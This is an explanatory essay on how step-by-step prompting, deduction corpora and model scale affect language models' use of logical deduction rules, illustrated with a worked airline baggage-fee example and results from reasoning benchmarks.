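# Step-by-step prompting and the use of deduction rules by large language models in realistic contexts

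## Deduction rules, step-by-step prompts and the case for combining them

Large language models are computer programs that produce text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. They learn to do this from very large amounts of human writing. People give them some tasks that involve applying rules, such as computing a tax bill, checking a tenant's claim against a housing statute, or pricing a suitcase. These tasks require deduction, which is reasoning where a conclusion follows from other statements by a fixed pattern.

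Researchers have tried two main ways of getting language models to deduce well: prompting them to write out their reasoning before they answer, and training them on thousands of worked deductions. In 2023 a Hitachi group that had built one such training set suggested that combining the two might work better on real-world problems.

### Premises, conclusions and validity

A deduction draws a conclusion from premises. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues at Hitachi, 2023) gives a simple example. From the premises "the Earth revolves around the sun" and "if the Earth revolves around the sun, the Earth has seasons", it follows that the Earth has seasons. This step does not depend on astronomy. If F stands for the first premise and G for the conclusion, the pattern is "F, and if F then G, so G", which logicians call modus ponens.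 Deduction rules are patterns that license a conclusion from premises whatever the premises are about, and modus ponens is the most intuitive of them.

A deduction rule is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which all its premises are true. The premises don't have to be true in fact. If we replace the second premise with "if the Earth revolves around the sun, the Earth does not have seasons", modus ponens yields the conclusion that the Earth has no seasons. The new premise and the conclusion are both false, but the step is still valid because anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion. A later paper, *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024), adds a step about an invented "Foo star" and "Bar star". That step is clearly valid, even though nobody can say whether its premises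 are true.

Other patterns are invalid, such as "F, and F or G, so G". If it is raining, then it is raining or snowing, but it does not follow that it is snowing. Valid rules besides modus ponens include one that joins two conditionals ("if F then G, and if G then H, so if F then H") and one that reverses and negates a conditional ("if F then G, so if not G then not F"). There are infinitely many valid rules, but the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a small set of basic rules, applied repeatedly, yields every valid rule of standard first-order logic. Proof depth is the number of successive steps between the given facts and the conclusion.

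### A baggage charge, worked out

An airline has two rules: sports equipment counts as a checked item, and a checked item over 23 kg costs $100 unless the passenger has gold status. Ben doesn't have gold status and checks skis weighing 26 kg. What does he pay?

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben's skis are sports equipment. | Unstated; common knowledge |
| 2 | Ben's skis count as a checked item. | Line 1 and the first rule |
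| 3 | The skis are over 23 kg. | The stated weight, plus arithmetic |
| 4 | Ben does not have gold status. | Stated fact; rules out the exception |
| 5 | Ben pays $100 for the skis. | Lines 2, 3 and 4 and the second rule |

Lines 2 and 5 both apply modus ponens, so the proof depth is two, not counting the arithmetic. In symbols, the second rule is (C ∧ O ∧ ¬G) → P. This means that if an item is checked (C) and (∧) over the limit (O), and its owner does not (¬) have gold status (G), then (→) the owner pays (P).

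Almost any adult would get this right without noticing line 1. But the airline never wrote down that skis are sports equipment, and without that premise the first rule does not apply to skis. Line 4 is just as easy to skip. If the facts did not include Ben's status, C and O would hold but ¬G would be missing, so nothing would follow about the charge and the correct answer would be "unknown". Morishita and colleagues describe the same mistake in general form, with F and "if F and G, then H" as the premises. In preliminary experiments, they often saw models conclude H, which they attributed to training examples that show when a conclusion follows but never when it does not.

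A check-in agent who finds no gold number on the booking will probably charge the $100 anyway, assuming that no record means no status. This is a sensible default rather than a deduction, because the agent has to reverse the charge if Ben produces a gold card, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises anyone adds. People also go beyond deduction when they interpret "unless". Read strictly, the rule leaves open what a gold passenger pays, although every traveller would take it to mean that the fee does not apply.

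### What a realistic context adds

So solving even a two-rule problem takes more than the two rules. Morishita and colleagues discuss what a model might have to do to use deduction rules in a realistic context, and the example of Ben's skis illustrates most of it.

A model might have to combine the rules with common sense, as in line 1. It might also have to use several rules at once and jump to the next conclusion. For example, the agent looks at the scale and the booking and asks for $100 without stating lines 2 to 4. The jump is fine, but it makes the reasoning harder to check, because no single textbook rule leads from what the agent saw to what the agent asked for. Finally, the model might have to judge whether a step is valid in the overall context. Someone who has read only "a checked item over 23 kg costs $100" would see the charge as a valid use of modus ponens, but an exception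 on another page of the tariff could defeat it.

The Hitachi group add another demand that textbook exercises remove, which is collecting the relevant facts. At an airport, Ben's status is in a database, the weight is on a display, and the two rules that matter are somewhere among dozens about pets, wheelchairs and musical instruments. The other rules are distractors, meaning facts or rules that the proof does not need. A search system may also miss something the proof does need. The group suggest two sources for the facts: the knowledge a language model has from its training on human text, and a retrieval system that searches a collection of documents. They also mention abduction, which is reasoning from a conclusion back to a hidden premise. For example, Ben's brother, seeing a $100 charge for overweight skis on the card statement, might infer that Ben has lost his gold status.

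### Two routes, and two ways of scoring them

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) calls a prompt few-shot if it contains a few worked examples of the task and zero-shot if it contains none. Either kind can get a model to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used few-shot prompts in which every example had a question, the reasoning and the answer. For the baggage case, such a prompt would work through the charges of a few other passengers line by line and then present Ben's. Kojima and colleagues used no examples and instead added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Neither method changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

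Fine-tuning alters a model's weights by training it further, here on outputs that it learns to imitate. For deduction, these outputs usually come from a deduction corpus, a large set of problems generated by a program. Each problem has some facts, a hypothesis, a label (proved, disproved or unknown) and usually a proof. In the 2023 Hitachi corpus, the program fills the logical patterns with random content, so a premise might read "If the hamburger runs, then Peter answers". The model therefore has to rely on the deduction rules, because knowledge about hamburgers doesn't help.

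Scoring only the labels is easy but misleading. Answer accuracy is the share of problems a model labels correctly. Proof accuracy is the share for which it also gives a correct proof. If a model's answer is that Ben owes $100 because skis are awkward to carry, the answer is right but the proof is wrong. With three labels, blind guessing would score about 33 percent on answers and zero on proofs. Morishita and colleagues report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, labelled 52.4 percent of one version of the Hitachi problems correctly but proved only 12.8 percent. Proof accuracy is the relevant measure for anyone who has to defend a decision to a passenger or a tax office.

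### The 2023 proposal

Training on a deduction corpus and step-by-step prompting have roughly opposite weaknesses. Wei and colleagues point out that a handful of worked examples takes little effort to write, whereas writing out reasoning for a whole fine-tuning set could be prohibitively expensive. They mention synthetic data, such as a deduction corpus, as a possible solution. But a corpus of running hamburgers contains nothing like line 1 of Ben's case. A prompted model has learned about skis from its training text, but Wei and colleagues note that nothing guarantees its reasoning steps are correct. They also leave open whether a network that writes such steps is "reasoning" at all.

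Morishita and colleagues arrive at the idea of a combination from their work on training. Training on their corpus improved a model's performance on EntailmentBank, a set of science problems with human-written proofs, but no more than training on an older corpus with far fewer deduction rules. They suspect that real problems require larger steps, each equivalent to many of the small ones in their corpus, and that their models could not yet combine enough small steps. Models might therefore need additional training to use deduction rules well in context. They also say that large models can already use deduction rules in a realistic context "given appropriate prompts", citing Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues. They suggest that integrating this approach with training on deduction corpora could be promising.

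The evidence cited for the remark is thinner than the wording suggests. The two 2022 papers tested models on arithmetic word problems, common-sense questions, and small symbolic puzzles such as tracking a coin through a series of flips. Neither gave a model a set of written rules to apply to a case. A few items come close to the first demand, which is to combine a rule with common sense. One worked example in the prompts of Wei and colleagues concerns whether a pear would sink in water. It reasons that a pear is less dense than water and would therefore float. The general rule about density is never stated, much as nobody states that skis are sports equipment. With prompts of this sort, Google's PaLM, a very large model for its time, was 95.4 percent accurate at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, compared with 84 percent for an unaided sports enthusiast.

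On another commonsense set, CommonsenseQA, the gain was minimal. When Kojima and colleagues tried their single-sentence prompt on that set with a different model, accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. These tests do not include exceptions on another page, distractors or missing facts, so the remark is better read as a hypothesis about realistic rule use than as a finding.

The Hitachi group didn't try the combination either. In one paper, they fine-tuned T5, a much smaller model, on their problems, and separately gave GPT-4 and two other large models ten worked examples with an instruction to think step by step. "Integrate" could also mean training a model on a corpus and then prompting it to reason in steps, training it on reasoning that a prompted model wrote, or building a corpus whose problems look more like Ben's. These are different experiments, and one could fail while another worked.

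### Models that reason without a prompt

The proposal assumed that a model reasons in steps when a prompt makes it do so, but this soon stopped being true of the leading models. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which had learned to use a chain of thought through reinforcement learning, or training by reward instead of imitation (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). OpenAI changed its advice to users accordingly. In *Reasoning best practices*, an undated guide to o1 and its successors, the company says that telling these models to think step by step is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance.

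By late 2026, it was harder to stop a top model from reasoning than to get it to reason. Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject any request to turn their reasoning off, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, though some of its smaller models still allow it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" also did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning, except at the lowest effort setting.

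This makes it harder to tell what a step-by-step prompt adds, because that requires a comparison with the same model answering directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 had done nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. They then measured the effect on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning switched off. On competition mathematics, a step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the answers the model gave when asked for the answer alone. The gain was 16.0 points over the answers it gave when the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer and cut the model off a few words later. On a set of logic and language tasks, the gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points. The prompt therefore helped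 substantially, but the model had already been getting much of the same benefit by reasoning without being asked to.

The prompt now mostly has to supply the airline's rules, Ben's facts, and a request for a proof in some checkable form. That request matters more than it used to because the reasoning text that Anthropic returns to users is at most a summary of the raw chain of thought. An outsider who wants to measure proof accuracy on these models therefore has to score the proof in the answer itself.

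## How a prompt makes a model reason in steps

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Under a direct prompt, the model writes the answer first, so it has only the question to work from. A step-by-step prompt gets the model to write other text first, so it predicts the answer from that text as well as the question.

### Ben's skis under three prompts

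Suppose a prompt contains the airline's two rules, the facts about Ben, and the question of what he pays for the skis. The table shows three ways to end the prompt, each with an invented but typical continuation.

| Prompt | What the user adds | What a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "The answer is" | "$100." |
| Zero-shot, step by step | "Let's think step by step." | "Skis are sports equipment, so they count as a checked item. They weigh 26 kg, which is over 23 kg. Ben does not have gold status, so Ben pays $100." |
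| Few-shot, with worked reasoning | Ahead of Ben's question, the same question about Ana, a gold passenger with a 25 kg surfboard, and this answer: "A surfboard is sports equipment, so it counts as a checked item. It is over 23 kg, but Ana has gold status, so the fee does not apply. The answer is $0." | "Skis are sports equipment, so they count as a checked item. They are over 23 kg, and Ben does not have gold status, so the fee applies. The answer is $100." |

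All three prompts can produce the right charge, but only the last two produce something that Ben could dispute.

The zero-shot method needs two calls to the model. In the first, Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with the trigger sentence and collected the reasoning. In the second, they pasted that reasoning after the question, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number the model wrote as the answer. A few-shot prompt needs only one call because its examples show how an answer should end.

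Ana's example also shows the model how to read "unless" and that it may supply an unstated premise (surfboards are sports equipment), neither of which the airline's rules make clear. It doesn't show the model when to stop, so the prompt would need another example in which the passenger's status is missing and the answer is "unknown".

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tested 16 trigger sentences on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, using a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7 percent accuracy and "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5, but "Let's think" gave only 57.5. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8, about the same as using no trigger (17.7). The choice of worked examples also matters. The model scored 88.2 percent on MultiArith with worked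 examples from arithmetic, but only 27.0 with examples from a multiple-choice common-sense test, far below its score with "Let's think step by step" and no examples.

### Many lines of reasoning, one answer

Probability gives a compact description of what happens when a model reasons first. Let x be the question, r the reasoning the model writes, and a the answer. Then

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

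In words, the chance of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning the model might write. Each line contributes the chance that the model writes it, multiplied by the chance that the model then gives that answer. A prompt works mainly on the first factor. It makes useful lines of reasoning more likely, where a direct prompt leaves r empty. (The second factor can surprise as well, since models sometimes write one thing and answer another.)

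Imagine that a model could treat Ben's case in four ways, and that each leads to its answer with certainty:

| Line of reasoning | Chance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rules never mention skis, so no fee applies | 0.35 | $0 |
| Skis are sports equipment, hence a checked item, overweight, no gold status | 0.25 | $100 |
| Starts from the weight, then checks the status, then the type of item | 0.20 | $100 |
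| Charges $100 for each of the 3 kg over the limit | 0.20 | $300 |

The likeliest single line is wrong. But the two correct lines add up to 0.45, which makes $100 the likeliest answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method. The usual procedure at the time was greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token and so follows one line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 lines of reasoning at random from the model's probabilities, discarded the reasoning, and took the most common answer. For Ben, about 18 of the 40 samples would give $100, and the other two answers would get about 14 and 8. The share of samples that give an answer estimates the sum in the formula, so nobody has to list every possible r.

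On GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. On CommonsenseQA, the score rose only from 79.0 to 80.7 percent. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution's text, adjusted for length, gave 74.1 percent on GSM8K, almost the same as a plain count. The model had assigned about equal probabilities to its various solutions, so the probabilities were little help in telling good reasoning from bad.

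The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where different mistakes tend to produce different answers. It is less safe for rules. Suppose Ben's status is missing from the record and 70 percent of a model's lines of reasoning overlook the exception. Those lines all end at $100, so the vote will nearly always return $100, whereas a single sample would sometimes return "unknown". Voting also selects an answer rather than a proof, so it doesn't help a passenger who wants to see the grounds for a charge.

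### Why written steps add computing power

There is also a mathematical reason to expect that writing out steps helps. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text draws on information from other positions in parallel. The designers fix the number of layers, so a model that answers immediately goes through the same number of successive stages whether the rulebook has two rules or two thousand.

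Computer scientists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. A transformer that answers without intermediate tokens can only solve problems in a class called TC0, provided that it stores each number in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows, their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and their gates compute "and", "or", "not" or "majority" over any number of inputs.

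Intermediate tokens raise this limit by an amount that depends on their number. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer gains little if the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete reasoning problem on which this would help. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, which reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary algorithms can solve in time bounded by some fixed power of the input length.

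In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer can't store the tape, but it can work out what any cell contains. It adds up the moves so far to find the machine's current position, looks back for the last time the machine was at that position, and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

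Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe a process closer to writing a proof on paper, in which a transformer writes down the outputs of a circuit's gates one after another. Each written value becomes an input like any other, so the next gate starts again from depth zero. In the same way, once a model has written "Ben's skis count as a checked item", it can use that line as directly as it uses the airline's own rules.

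Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the idea to school mathematics. Under a standard assumption about complexity classes, they showed that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which no transformer within those limits can directly evaluate every arithmetic expression or solve every system of linear equations. A transformer of constant size can do both if it writes out the derivation.

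### What this means for if-then rules

The same holds for deduction. If we treat "Ben does not have gold status" as a statement in its own right, N, the baggage rule becomes C ∧ O ∧ N → P, a list of conditions joined by "and", with one conclusion. Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses. A simple algorithm finds everything that follows from a set of them. It marks the given facts, then goes through the rules and marks each conclusion whose conditions are all marked, repeating this until a round adds nothing. Every round but the last marks at least one new statement, so there is at most one more round than there are statements. The problem is therefore in the complexity class P.

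It is also P-complete, so a very simple computation can translate any problem in P into a question about Horn clauses. If a transformer could decide every such question in one pass, it could use that translation to solve every problem in P, and TC0 would equal P. Kolaitis and Sengupta list that equality as an open question. Most complexity theorists expect it to be false, and if they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can handle every set of if-then rules without writing out intermediate steps.

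When each rule has a single condition ("if A then B"), asking whether a fact leads to a conclusion is the same as asking whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even this problem is one a transformer cannot solve if it answers at once, again on a standard assumption, but that a number of written steps proportional to the square of the input length is enough. Nobody knows a polynomial method for checking what follows from rules that use "or" and "not" without restriction, so for those even a polynomial chain of thought may not suffice.

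These limits concern problems that grow without bound. The question about Ben takes only two steps, which fit easily into a few dozen layers, so the limits don't imply that a model needs to write anything down to answer it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on questions with two linked parts, in which early layers identified the intermediate item and later layers used it without the model writing anything in between.

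The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so a model with enough steps to write a correct deduction may still write an incorrect one. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also relies on small changes to the standard architecture and on an idealised form of attention, in which each position gives equal weight to every position it consults and ignores the rest. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the theory to the behaviour of trained models "a central challenge".

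Wei and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on the theory, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (weights). On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.5 percent with ordinary examples and 14.3 percent with worked reasoning. It scored 6.4 percent when the examples had rows of dots in place of reasoning, which made the model write extra tokens with no content, and 6.1 percent when the reasoning came after the answer. So extra tokens alone didn't help, and neither did a reminder of relevant knowledge that came too late to use. This fits the theory quite well, since a dot records no intermediate result. But LaMDA had not been trained to use dots, and a model that had might do better.

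Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* that explanations based on computational depth ignore the model's uncertainty about which task it faces. In their mathematical model, every document comes from a hidden task, and a prompt is evidence about which one. Ordinary examples narrow down the task, while worked reasoning also indicates how to divide a hard task into smaller ones that the model mastered in training. That would help to explain why common-sense examples did so little for arithmetic, and why "Let's think" worked so much less well than a sentence only three words longer. I think the two accounts are compatible, because depth limits what a model can do with its steps and the prompt affects which steps it writes.

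### The evidence from 2022

The original experiments had a narrower scope than any of these theories. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and gave them to models from five families, the largest being PaLM with 540 billion parameters. Kojima and colleagues tested their single sentence on 12 sets of problems, mostly with the instruction-trained GPT-3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these tests.

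| Task | Model and prompt | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | PaLM, few-shot | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | PaLM, few-shot | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | PaLM, few-shot | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Working out a date | PaLM, few-shot | 49.0 | 65.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | PaLM, few-shot | 78.1 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3, zero-shot | 10.4 | 40.7 |
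| Tracking three shuffled objects | GPT-3, zero-shot | 31.3 | 52.4 |

Problems that took several steps showed large gains, but one-step problems showed none. The gains also depended on model size. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, got slightly worse on GSM8K when the prompt included worked reasoning (4.9 to 4.1 percent). Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, although in their own results the 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 9.6 to 29.9 percent.

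A few of the gains are partly due to a weak baseline. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-3's accuracy from 12.8 to 91.4 percent on a coin-flipping task with yes-or-no answers, but random guessing would have scored about 50. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the direct answer with the plain phrase "The answer is", the baseline rose to 53.8. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, the same change removed the gain. Accuracy had risen from 12.7 to 54.8 percent with the original wording, but it fell from 54.3 to 52.3 with the plain phrase.

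Arithmetic was a smaller part of the difficulty than the choice of tasks suggests. When Wei and colleagues passed PaLM's equations to a calculator, its GSM8K score rose only from 56.9 to 58.6 percent, so calculation errors explained few of its remaining mistakes. Of 50 wrong LaMDA solutions they read, only 8 percent were wrong just in the calculation, while 54 percent had serious errors of understanding or coherence. The hard part was turning a story into a series of statements, each of which depended on earlier ones.

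That is close to deduction in form. If there are 36 penguins and a third of them go swimming, then 12 go swimming. But such problems use rules of arithmetic and everyday life that the model has already learned, and they always have an answer. The shuffled-objects task is closer to Ben's case, because the model has to take a list of arbitrary swaps as given and work out the result. GPT-3's accuracy on it rose from roughly chance to just over half, which is still too low for work such as running a check-in desk.

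Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two. In one exception, a third of a group of penguins swim, another third go inside to eat, and the question is how many are left. LaMDA worked out that 12 swim and 12 eat, then gave the correct answer, 12, without subtracting. A model rarely gets the right answer by luck when the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues warn that this is much more common with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. A deduction problem with three possible labels has the same weakness.

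### Where the gain lies, and how it has shrunk

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern in the table. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) combined results from many experiments. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, step-by-step prompts brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. Elsewhere the effects were much smaller or even negative, and the benefit was often negligible on common-sense questions and tests of factual knowledge. Pan and colleagues also describe experiments with puzzles on which people do worse if they deliberate. Step-by-step prompts made models do substantially worse on these puzzles too.

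This is only partly encouraging for rule-following. In Ben's problem, symbolic logic comes after someone has established that skis are sports equipment and that no other page of the tariff applies, so a prompt that helps with lines 2 and 5 may do little for line 1. The gain isn't guaranteed even on pure deduction. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, improved only slightly with step-by-step prompts on one set of deduction problems.

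The prompt also helps less now that models have come to reason without it. In 2022, it raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 39 points. Qwen4-Max gained far less on competition mathematics when Ariel and colleagues compared the prompt with a request for the answer alone. These results come from different tests and different kinds of model, so the difference between them does not measure how much the benefit has shrunk over time.

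Worked examples can still show a model what form a proof should take, but they may not help it much with problems harder than the examples. After seeing examples with two-word names, PaLM joined the last letters of two words almost perfectly, but those of four words correctly 63 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues cite a similar result from Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Worked reasoning helped there only if the examples closely resembled the test problem, and the benefit faded quickly as the problems became more complex than the examples. A worked example about Ana's surfboard is therefore a good guide to a question about Ben's skis, but it would be a poor guide to a tariff in which the charge depends on a chain of ten rules.

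## Choosing the next step in a long deduction

In a long tariff, the facts about a passenger allow many valid steps, and most of them have nothing to do with the charge. Suppose Ben's airline has these five rules:

| Rule | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | If an item is sports equipment, it counts as a checked item. |
| 2 | If an item is sports equipment, it must travel in a hard case. |
| 3 | If an item is over 23 kg, it gets a heavy label. |
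| 4 | If a checked item is over 23 kg and its owner does not have gold status, the owner pays $100. |
| 5 | If an item has a heavy label, two handlers must lift it. |

This time the record includes every fact: Ben's skis are sports equipment, they weigh over 23 kg, and Ben does not have gold status. Rules 1, 2 and 3 all apply, and each yields a valid conclusion, but only rule 1 leads towards the $100 charge. A model that starts with rule 3 can go on to rule 5 and validly conclude that two handlers lift the skis, without proving anything about the charge.

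Checking whether a step is valid requires looking only at the premises it uses. Judging whether the step is useful is much harder, because that depends on the goal and on all the rules that might apply later. The risk of failure also grows with each fork, where the model must choose between branches. If a model took the useful branch 90 percent of the time and never recovered from a wrong turn, it would complete 59 percent of proofs with five forks (0.9⁵) and 21 percent with fifteen (0.9¹⁵).

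### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Saparov and He (2022) measured the two abilities separately in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. In their test, PrOntoQA, a program generates a small hierarchy of categories with names such as "wumpus" and puts an individual in one of them. The model must then judge whether a statement about the individual is true. The proofs need only modus ponens, used one, three or five times. Because the program builds every sentence from a simple grammar, a second program can translate each sentence of a model's chain of thought back into logic and check it.

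In an example that uses ordinary words, Saparov and He give the premises that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The task is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous. A model that has written "Fae is a carnivore" could finish in one more step. If it writes "Fae is a mammal" instead, they class the step as valid but misleading. If it writes that every carnivore is a cat, the step is invalid because no premise supports it.

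In one study, an instruction-trained GPT-3 was given eight worked examples and tested on 400 problems in each condition. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2 percent of its steps followed strictly by modus ponens and 5.9 percent were invalid. Yet accuracy on these problems fell to chance when the premises appeared in reverse order of their use in the proof. Failed proofs first left the correct path far more often through a valid but misleading step than through an invalid one. The model sometimes returned to the correct path, but this became less likely the longer it had been off it.

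In smaller models, the first error was more often an invalid or skipped step. So as models grew, their individual steps improved and planning became the main source of failure. The pattern held under more elaborate prompting, whether it took a vote over many samples or used worked examples in which a search reaches dead ends and backtracks.

### Proofs that begin with a supposition

Modus ponens is the easiest rule to plan with, because it only adds to what the premises have established. In 2023 Saparov and colleagues published a sequel to PrOntoQA that covers six deduction rules and proofs that combine them. The rules are modus ponens, joining two statements with "and", taking one statement out of such a pair, weakening F to "F or G", proof by cases, and proof by contradiction.

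Proof by cases has the form "F or G; if F then H; if G then H; so H". For example, if Ben's skis will travel either in the hold or as freight, and skis need a tag either way, then Ben's skis need a tag. In a proof by contradiction, we suppose the opposite of what we want to prove and derive something impossible. To prove that Ben does not have gold status, we suppose that he does. If gold passengers never pay for skis, then Ben did not pay for his. But his receipt shows a charge for them, so he does not have gold status.

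Proof by cases and proof by contradiction both require the prover to assume something that no premise states, work out what follows, and then drop the assumption. The premises don't determine which assumption to try, so there are many more possible next steps. Saparov and colleagues found that the models they tested could combine rules but had difficulty with proofs longer than the worked examples. The models also needed an explicit demonstration to produce either of these two kinds of proof.

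Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, tested 23 small open models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters each, on the sequel's problems. Every model scored above 95 percent on the simple "and" and "or" rules. Proof by contradiction was much harder. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved none of 100 problems, and a version of Stable LM 2 with 1.6 billion parameters solved 22.

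Hsiao and Dutta interpret such gaps as signs that a model must reach a certain size to use a rule. This is doubtful for proof by cases, because in their tests a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters scored zero while an OpenELM model with only 270 million scored 41 percent. The two families also differ in training data and design, so the results are better evidence about which rules are hard than about how large a model must be to use them.

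### The order of the rules on the page

The order of premises doesn't change what follows from them, but Saparov and He's model was sensitive to it. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect on its own. They generated problems that need 4 to 12 if-then rules, wrote each problem's rules in several orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid.

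To measure disorder, they used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of rules:

τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

A list in the order of the proof has τ = 1, and the reverse list has τ = −1. At τ = 0.5, three quarters of the pairs are in order. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs for problems with 12 rules and no distractors.

| τ | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo |
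|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5 | 88.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 82.0 | 65.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 84.5 | 59.5 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 84.0 | 57.5 | 1.5 |

GPT-4-turbo did better when the list was exactly reversed than when it was mildly shuffled, perhaps because the reversed list suits a proof that works back from the goal. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, got steadily worse as the order moved further from the original. Adding distractors lowered both models' scores further and increased the effect of order.

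The most common error was usually an invented fact. For PaLM 2-L, the share of proofs that failed this way rose from 8.5 percent when the rules were listed in proof order to 30.0 percent when they were listed in reverse. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to use rules in the order listed, and when the next rule does not yet apply, they may make up the fact that it needs. If rule 4 came first in Ben's tariff, a model might assert that the skis are a checked item without deriving it. That happens to be true of skis, but the same assertion about a heavy cabin bag would produce a charge that the passenger doesn't owe.

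When rules are listed in the order the proof uses them, the next useful rule is always the next one on the page, so a model that reads from top to bottom hardly has to choose. Real tariffs group their rules by subject, so the order doesn't show which rule to apply next.

### How far ahead a model must look

PrOntoQA is now too easy for leading models. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) report in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 all scored 100 percent on its five-step problems. Researchers need harder problems, and a way to measure their difficulty, to find where such models fail.

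Proof depth is a poor measure of how hard it is to choose a step, because a thousand rules in a single chain make a very long proof but leave only one rule to apply at each point. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to settle the choice. Suppose A implies both B and C, B implies D, C implies E, and the goal is to get from A to E. The first round of searching outwards from A reaches B and C, which leaves both options open. The second reaches D and E, which shows that C is the right first step, so the lookahead is two. The number of branches, also two here, is the number of steps available at the start.

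Rameshkumar and colleagues generated problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and tested three reasoning models (R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3) and two others (GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3). In the version written as if-then sentences, the model only had to give the next step. The reasoning models handled larger lookaheads than the others, but their accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of around 16 to 32. It fell to about a half on problems with two branches and about a quarter on problems with four, the scores expected from guessing. A short conventional program solves all of these problems in time proportional to their size.

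A second version presented the same networks as lists of numbered links and asked for the whole path. Accuracy held up to greater lookaheads, dropping at roughly 100 to 200. It also fell on long single chains, which offer no choice of path, but every model was nearly perfect when the links were listed in order. So part of the difficulty is finding the next link in a long text. Limits on output length don't explain the failures, because the reasoning models rarely reached them and tended to write less as problems got harder.

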